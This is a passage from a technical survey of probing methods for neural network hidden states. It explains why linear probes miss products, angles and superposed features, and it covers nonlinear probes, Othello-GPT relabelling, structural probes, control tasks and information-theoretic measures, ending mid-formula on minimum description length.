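A ridge probe's weights depend on the target only through its covariance with each coordinate of the hidden state. If all these covariances are zero, the best linear probe predicts the target's mean for every input, at any penalty strength, even when the hidden state determines the target exactly. A linear probe can miss a product of two properties entirely, while curves, distances and superposition usually cause it to miss only part of the target. Researchers have found such failures in trained networks, but in several cases a linear probe worked with a different target.

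### Products

Suppose that a hidden state has two independent coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the target is their product. Since $a^2 = 1$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, ab) = E[a^2 b] - E[a]\,E[ab] = E[b] - 0 = 0 ,$$

and the same holds for $b$. Both weights are 0, so $R^2 = 0$, and more data won't help. A probe that can multiply the two coordinates gets $R^2 = 1$. Spreading $a$ and $b$ over thousands of coordinates makes no difference, because a weighted sum of those coordinates is still a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$.

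The result changes if the two values are not equally common. If $a$ and $b$ each equal +1 three quarters of the time, their means are 0.5 and the covariance of each with the product is 0.375. The best linear probe then reaches $R^2 = 0.4$ because the product is more often +1 when $a$ is +1, although the probe still can't multiply $a$ and $b$.

### The Othello board

The best-known case of a hidden product comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board state or the disc colours. The network's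 top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states contained the board. For each square, they trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, but a neural network with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7%. The same kind of neural network had an error of at least 25% on an untrained transformer, so the low error depended on the transformer's training. Li and colleagues also changed hidden states until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the transformer's predicted moves changed to suit that board. They concluded that the transformer represented the board nonlinearly.

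Nanda doubted this, expecting that the transformer stored simpler features linearly and that the nonlinear probe computed the board from them. Some neurons in the network were active only on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This suggested that the transformer tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" and trained new linear probes. The accuracies at layer 6 were as follows:

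| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.8% |
| Neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The relabelling multiplies each disc's colour by the player to move. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when $m = cp$ is +1. Since $p^2 = 1$, the colour is $c = mp$. If the transformer stores $m$ and $p$ along two directions, a probe for colour has to compute their product. Because $p$ is +1 about half the time, $m$ alone is almost useless for predicting colour.

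Two results support this explanation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the post that first described the finding, Nanda reports that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, classified the colours almost perfectly. On those moves $p$ hardly varies, so colour equals ownership up to a sign. The probe also worked reasonably well on the other moves once Nanda flipped its output. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another transformer of the same design and found that a linear probe predicted which player was to move with over 99% accuracy. Both factors are therefore linearly decodable, even though their product isn't. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues computed colour by extracting both factors and combining them.

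The linear probe for colour still reached about 75% accuracy, but most of this probably came from empty squares. A game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 53% of the squares are occupied over a whole game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73%, of the time. Overall accuracy can therefore look reasonable even when the probe cannot tell the two colours apart.

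The relabelled directions also worked in interventions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added that square's "mine" direction to the hidden state at every layer. They then counted the transformer's errors on the altered board, both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The average number of errors was 2.72 without an intervention and 0.10 with one. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which uses the nonlinear probe to adjust the hidden state step by step, averaged 0.12 errors.

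The linear representation of the Othello board seems fairly robust. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer transformer, though it is unclear how much a probe could learn from the list of moves alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features.

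### Angles

A linear probe can also fail because the target wraps around. Suppose that a hidden state stores an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle, and that $\theta$ is spread evenly from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The covariance of $\theta$ with $\cos\theta$ is 0 by symmetry, and its covariance with $\sin\theta$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \theta \sin\theta \, d\theta = 1 .$$

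The variance of $\sin\theta$ is 1/2, so the best linear prediction is $2\sin\theta$. It explains a variance of $1^2/(1/2) = 2$ out of a total of $\pi^2/3$, which gives

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61 .$$

The errors are largest near the point where the angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$. At $\theta = 3$, the prediction is 0.28. Separate linear probes for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ would each reach $R^2 = 1$, and their outputs determine the angle exactly.

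The direction of the angle probe has little meaning either, because it depends on where the numbering of the angles starts. If the researcher measures the same angles from 0 to $2\pi$ instead, the hidden states and the score of 0.61 stay the same, but the best prediction becomes $\pi - 2\sin\theta$, so the probe points the opposite way.

If the data cover only part of the circle, a linear probe may score well without revealing the curve. For angles spread evenly over half the circle, from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, the same calculation gives $R^2 = 96/\pi^4$, or about 0.99. So even when a probe scores highly for a quantity such as birth year, the hidden states may still lie along a curve.

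### Circles and curves in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. In their example, latitude and longitude are two separate features, because knowing one gives little information about the other. A circular feature is irreducible, because the cosine of an angle leaves only two possible values for its sine.

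Their search used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, kept only one group's contribution to the hidden states, and examined the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to add days or months, such as working out which day comes two days after Saturday.

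A linear probe that predicts the weekday as a number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, would do badly on such a circle, with an $R^2$ of 0.66 if the seven days are evenly spaced. But a linear classifier can pick out each day perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the other six. Engels and colleagues say that these features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

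It's less clear that the points between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models and report their main results for Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average hidden states of the seven days, then moved the hidden state along this ring at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if it were switching between seven states.

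They also tested whether the gaps between days encode the time of day, using prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}." Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart on the ring, but changing the time shifted a day by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation due to time, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving the hidden state along the ring barely affected the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Hidden states from ordinary text also clustered around the seven days. When a probe fits a sine and a cosine to the days, the angles between days therefore may not represent intermediate times.

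Continuous quantities are a better place to look for genuine curves. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) cites growing evidence that models represent such quantities on curves and surfaces, called manifolds, that bend through many dimensions. In one of the cited works, a 2025 study of a counting task, Gurnee and colleagues divide the range of a quantity into bins and train a linear classifier for each bin. Together, the classifiers describe a curve that a single regression would flatten.

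### Learning the target along with the probe

Modell's own method, the Manifold Probe, searches for the functions of a quantity that a linear probe can predict best. An ordinary ridge probe takes a fixed target $z$, such as the year. The Manifold Probe replaces it with an unknown function $f(z)$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w \cdot h_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f) ,$$

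where $h_i$ is the hidden state for row $i$ and $J(f)$ measures how sharply $f$ bends. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would give a perfect and useless fit. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For an angle stored on a circle, it would find the cosine and sine, or a rotated version of them, without the researcher having to suggest either.

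Modell fits each function by alternating between two ridge regressions. One finds the weights on the hidden state while $f$ is fixed, and the other finds the coefficients of $f$ while those weights are fixed. Modell writes $f$ as a sum of smooth curve segments called splines. He proves that this procedure reaches the best solution under mild conditions, so it keeps one of the main advantages of ordinary ridge regression. The last step predicts the hidden state from each function, as an encoding probe would, and the resulting directions trace out the curve in the space of hidden states.

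Modell applied the method to layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. For the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, so an ordinary ridge probe trained to predict the year already had nearly the best single target. But other functions of the year were also linearly decodable from the hidden states. When Modell rotated the top five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, though their test $R^2$ values were only 0.34 to 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function scored higher than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

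Modell also intervened on the model by adding the point on the time curve for a chosen year to a title's hidden state. This made the model more likely to complete a prompt about the release date with a year close to the chosen one, so the curve affects the output, at least in the earlier layers. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, and had disappeared by layer 20. But the method needs a lot of data, and Modell estimates that large models might require tens of thousands of examples.

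### Distances between words

Some properties, such as the distance between two words in a dependency tree, belong to pairs of words. Each word in the tree except the root links to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the dog barked", "the" links to "dog" and "dog" links to "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two links apart.

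A weighted sum of the difference between two hidden states can't predict this distance. Swapping the words reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the distance unchanged, so if the data include every pair in both orders, all the covariances are zero. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning got around this with what they called a structural probe. It applies a matrix $B$ to the hidden states and uses the squared distance between the results,

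$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 = (h_i - h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i - h_j) ,$$

as its prediction for the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. Although $B$ is a linear map, the prediction is quadratic in the hidden states. Training adjusts $B$ to bring the predictions close to the true distances, and an algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance.

The square is there because ordinary distances can't match a branching tree exactly. If "barked" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 for each linked pair and 2 for "the" and "barked", matching the number of links between the words. Squared distances can match any tree exactly if each link gets its own perpendicular direction, because each link on the path between two words then adds 1 to their squared distance, by Pythagoras' theorem.

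White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a kernel would do better. Using the same kind of Gaussian similarity as in kernel ridge regression, they replaced the squared distance with

$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width. The number of weights in $B$ stays the same. On a multilingual version of BERT, this raised the share of correctly recovered links in all six languages they tested. In English it rose from 58.0% to 62.8%, and the gains ranged from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

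The formula doesn't support that conclusion. For a given $B$, the kernel distance increases with the original squared distance, so both probes rank the word pairs in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on this order. The original probe would therefore find the same tree as the kernel probe if it used the same $B$, so the gain must come from training, which led to a different $B$.

The likely reason, which White and colleagues point out, is that the kernel distance never exceeds 2. The probe therefore can't match long distances, and training concentrates on nearby words, which matter most for recovering links. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Their penalty on the size of $B$ may also have contributed. The kernel probe thus seems to have had a more suitable training objective, and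 its score doesn't show that a linear map couldn't recover the syntax.

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe, partly because they found its distance unclearly described. They designed a variant that applies a nonlinear function to each word before comparing the two. On English text, using the last layer of BERT, it recovered 69.7% of the links, versus 66.7% for the original structural probe. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 60.8% and 60.1%. The ranking argument does not apply to this variant, so it may have found some nonlinear structure, but the gain nearly vanishes on the larger model.

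### Features in superposition

Superposition can defeat a linear probe because the feature directions overlap, so a weighted sum that responds to one feature also responds to others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example with two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Both are stored in a single coordinate,

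$$h = f_1 - f_2 .$$

The two features contribute equally to the variance of $h$, so a linear probe for $f_1$ has an $R^2$ of exactly 1/2, however rare the features are. A decoder that outputs $h$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.99 when $p = 0.01$.

The maximum average $R^2$ of linear probes falls as more features share the same coordinates. If $d$ uncorrelated features with equal variance share $m$ coordinates, the $R^2$ values of the best linear probes add up to at most $m$, so their average is at most $m/d$. For 100,000 such features in a hidden state with 4096 coordinates, the average is at most about 0.04.

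When a feature is either present or absent, a linear classifier can detect it accurately despite a low $R^2$ of this kind. In the two-feature example with small $p$, the linear probe outputs about 0.5 when only $f_1$ is present, −0.5 when only $f_2$ is, and 0 when neither is. These outputs are poor estimates of $f_1$, but in all three cases a threshold at 0.25 correctly determines whether $f_1$ is present.

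Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear classifiers can fail too, when features appear in new combinations. A small calculation shows how. Take again three features whose directions are 120° apart in a plane, now with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866) .$$

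The training texts contain either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and the probe must classify whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. The weights (1, 0.577) have dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the first, second and third feature directions, so the probe outputs $z_1$ on texts with features 1 and 2, and $-z_3$ on texts with features 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.5 on this output classifies all of these texts correctly.

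On a text with features 1 and 3, the output is $z_1 - z_3$. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, the output is 0.3 and the probe gives the wrong answer. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, its accuracy on the new pairs is 62.5%. The hidden state still determines the strengths when at most two features are present, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions or on one of them. Sparse coding, which searches for the few features behind each hidden state, would make no mistakes.

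Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations. Sparse coding with the true feature directions classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 features. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions badly and did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which must also learn the directions, had no consistent advantage over a linear probe at any size.

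They also estimate whether real hidden states are wide enough for linear probes. For a million features with 100 present at once, they calculate that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical width of 4096 lies in between. However, the formulas they use, which come from Garg and colleagues and from sparse coding theory, hold only up to constant factors. They set those factors to 1, and nobody knows how many features a real model stores.

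In real language models, the methods differed very little in accuracy. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested them on eight text-classification datasets, including reviews, news topics and programming languages. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.79% for sparse coding with learned directions, 95.62% for a linear probe on the hidden states and 94.63% for a sparse autoencoder. Sparse coding beat the linear probe on six of the eight datasets, and its average lead of 0.17 points was the same in the much smaller Pythia-70M. These tests used familiar combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. Their simulations show how a linear probe could fail, but nobody has measured how often this happens in language models.

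### Choosing a different target

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can either switch to a nonlinear probe or keep the probe linear and transform the target. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron representing the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be closer to what the network does, since Newton's law uses the squared distance.

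A linear probe may lose little accuracy if a neuron's activation always rises with the property, but it can fail completely if the activation rises over part of the property's range and falls over the rest. For example, if a neuron holds the square of a distance, and the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for distance has an $R^2$ of 0.94. If the neuron instead holds the square of a position spread evenly between −1 and 1, the $R^2$ is 0. Even a nonlinear probe can only guess the position's sign, because squaring removes it.

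Changing the target keeps the probe linear, which is why the Othello interventions became simpler. But the right target may depend on information missing from the labels. Modell's method could not have solved the Othello problem from disc colours alone, because with only two colours, any function of the colour is the same target on a different scale. The labels would also have had to include whose turn it was, and a researcher who thought to include that would already have had most of the answer.

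## When a nonlinear probe scores higher, what has it found?

A nonlinear probe may score higher than a linear one because the hidden states contain the property in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or because the probe works out the property itself from other information in the hidden states. In several comparisons on language models, the gains were small, and sometimes the nonlinear probe scored lower. When a gain is large, researchers need further tests to tell where it comes from.

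### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compared ridge probes with their 256-neuron network on six datasets, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names or headlines. Three contained places, one each for the whole world, the United States and New York City. The other three contained the death years of historical figures across 3000 years, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

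With ridge probes, the test $R^2$ rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Asking for the fact in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. To compare the two kinds of probe, Gurnee and Tegmark used hidden states from 60% of the way through each model. The test $R^2$ values were as follows:

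| Dataset | 7B ridge | 7B network | 13B ridge | 13B network | 70B ridge | 70B network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
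| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear probe in nine of the 18 comparisons, by at most 0.020, and lower in the other nine, by at most 0.097. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that both are linearly decodable.

### How a nonlinear probe can lose

The network can represent every function that ridge can, even in the cases where it loses. Two neurons are enough to reproduce any weighted sum $s$, because $\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s) = s$. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network's error would therefore never exceed the ridge probe's.

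With limited data, the network's extra weights can lower its test score by letting it fit accidental patterns in the training rows. For the 7B model, the network has about a million weights, while the New York dataset has 19,838 rows, some of which are held out for testing. Overfitting does more harm when the hidden states explain little of the target, because there is then more noise to fit. The network fell furthest below ridge on the 7B model's headlines and the 70B model's New York places, where even ridge had an $R^2$ below 0.6.

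The difference in scores is the gain from fitting any nonlinear structure minus the loss from estimating more weights. A difference of 0.015 could be a gain of 0.05 minus a loss of 0.035. Similar scores therefore don't rule out nonlinear structure. They show only that this nonlinear probe couldn't gain much from it with this much data. Repeating the comparison with half the training rows would show whether the nonlinear probe improves relative to ridge as the number of rows grows. If it does, it might score higher than ridge on a larger dataset.

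A small gain also matters more when $R^2$ is already high. On world places, the 70B model's increase from 0.911 to 0.926 cuts the unexplained variance by 17%.

### Holding out whole countries

Even a ridge probe can supply information that the model doesn't represent. Suppose the hidden states have a separate direction for each country. A linear probe for latitude could then give each direction a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre. It would predict that latitude for every city in the country, although the model would represent only which country each city is in, not where the countries are.

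To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out all the places in one country, fitted the probe on the rest of the world, and predicted the missing places. They repeated this for other countries, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself. Random predictions give 0.5. For the 70B model, the results were:

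| Held-out block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The errors for dates barely changed. The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They add that larger groupings could still explain the result. For example, a direction for "in West Africa" would help the probe place a country left out of its training data.

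They also found several individual neurons whose input or output weights, used directly as a probe, track a place's coordinates or a date. These weights come from training the language model, so no probe could have learned the geography from the labels.

Testing on held-out countries would be especially useful for a nonlinear probe, because it can fit the outlines of the training countries more closely than a linear probe can. If its gain over the linear probe disappeared on held-out countries, the gain probably came from fitting those outlines.

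### Two comparisons from 2026

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a text about standing in a room, turning by multiples of 90° and seeing an object after each turn. The models had to name the object in view after the last turn. Linear probes decoded the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the prompt states both. They were less accurate on the absolute orientation after each turn. Orientation probes were more accurate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, than on the text-only LLaMA2-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28.

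Neural-network probes raised the accuracy for both models, though Yang and colleagues don't say by how much. Qwen stayed ahead, and its accuracy still rose and fell over the same layers. The gains are hard to interpret. Orientation is the sum of all the turns, minus any full circles, so if a hidden state contains the separate turns, a nonlinear probe might do part of this sum itself.

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied vision-language models, which process both images and text. They changed one spatial relation in each image caption, such as "on" to "beneath". They then tested whether a probe trained on the original captions could identify the new relation from the model's summary of the edited caption. Their score is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing among the 16 relations.

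At the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, the linear probe scored 0.066 and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.086, a difference of about five of the 242 test captions. Both scored far below the 0.359 of a linear probe given only the counts of each word in the caption, which supports the conclusion that the encoder's summary loses most of the information about the relation.

How much of the relation appears lost depends on the probe. The network scored only 0.218 on word counts, lower than the linear probe. The last layer therefore kept 39% of the word-count score with the network, compared with 18% with the linear probe. At layer 2, the network scored 0.214, so it could use the relation about as well as it could use the word counts. The linear probe scored only 0.045 there, and a researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that the relation was already mostly lost.

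### Testing probes on random labels

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case of a probe that learns the task itself. Some systems caption images by training a language model on the output of a frozen image encoder. One could call the language model a very large nonlinear probe of the encoder, but its ability to write captions clearly comes from its own training.

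Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by recognising the words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

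They also tested probes that predict which word each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. Here the control task used simple random rules, such as always linking a given word to the first word of the sentence. The bilinear probe multiplies the coordinates of two words' hidden states.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
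| Part of speech | Network, 1000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Network, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Syntax tree | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Syntax tree | Network, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Syntax tree | Network, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. The network's small gain on the real task may therefore reflect its capacity to memorise. Reducing it to 10 neurons cut accuracy very little and raised its selectivity. Penalising squared weights, as ridge does, also made the networks more selective. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, often didn't help.

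On syntax trees, the networks' advantage was larger. After Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, the best network still had 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They concluded that ELMo contains some information about syntax that a bilinear probe can't extract.

A nonlinear probe can combine features by itself, as its part-of-speech errors show. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do.

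### What selectivity can and can't show

High selectivity doesn't show which part of a model supplied the information, or whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, but Hewitt and Liang measured a selectivity of 20.6 even for an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Those vectors were trained, so they may have contained much of the information about parts of speech.

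Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model to state the tag. The probe's accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. A separate test suggested the opposite, so the paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A hidden state usually identifies its word, so a probe can use it to look up the random tag.

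The control task also has to suit the dataset. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words occur in both the training and test sentences. If every place name in a dataset is distinct, no probe could predict random coordinates for the held-out names, so the control would be uninformative. A better control would give each country a random position and test the probe on new places in the same countries. A high score would show that the probe could build a false map from country membership.

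*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control similarly. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Hidden states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC respectively.

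### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the hidden state $R$ and the property $T$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) ,$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. Nobody knows $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe that outputs probabilities gives an upper bound. Its average loss in bits is

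$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)] ,$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. This term is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R) .$$

A lower expected loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe found the property or learned the task, because any probe that predicts the property on new data must get the information from the hidden states.

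Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to the part-of-speech control is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although learning a language also requires memorising words. The control tags are also unrealistically simple, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, always has the same tag.

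Under their definition, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because different sentences almost certainly produce different hidden states. A perfect probe would therefore reveal nothing specific to BERT.

Real probes fall short of this. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and kept the one that did best on validation data. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText.

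BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, fastText appeared to contain 0.06 bits more information than BERT, which can't be true if BERT's hidden states identify the words. The estimates therefore depended on how easily the networks could learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and leave its definition to future work.

### Usable information

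*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. For example, an opponent's encrypted messages may have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they are of little use to someone who can't break the code.

Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of probes. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ be the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach from the hidden state, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest loss without any input. The usable information is

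$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) .$$

For linear probes and squared error, the loss without input is the target's variance, and the loss with input is the variance that the best linear probe leaves unexplained. The difference is the usable information, and dividing it by the target's variance gives $R^2$. If the probe family is unrestricted and the loss is in bits, the usable information is the mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues estimate. A linear probe's $R^2$ and the mutual information are therefore two versions of the same measure.

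Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, as Alain and Bengio's linear scores did. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this increase as making existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information for a given family of probes.

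With this definition, a higher $R^2$ for a neural network probe means that the hidden states contain information that such probes can use and linear probes can't. The measure always depends on both the hidden states and the probe family, so we don't need to attribute the higher score to one or the other. However, the definition uses the best probe in the family, and a probe fitted on a limited dataset may perform much worse, especially if the family is large.

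### Counting the cost of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes the effort of learning in a probe's score. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, which is 0.15 bits when $p = 0.9$ and 1 bit when $p = 0.5$. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

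One method is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels. Call the blocks $B_1, B_2, \ldots, B_S$. If the first block has $n_1$ rows and there are $K$ possible labels, the total length is

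$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_j \mid h_j)} ,$$

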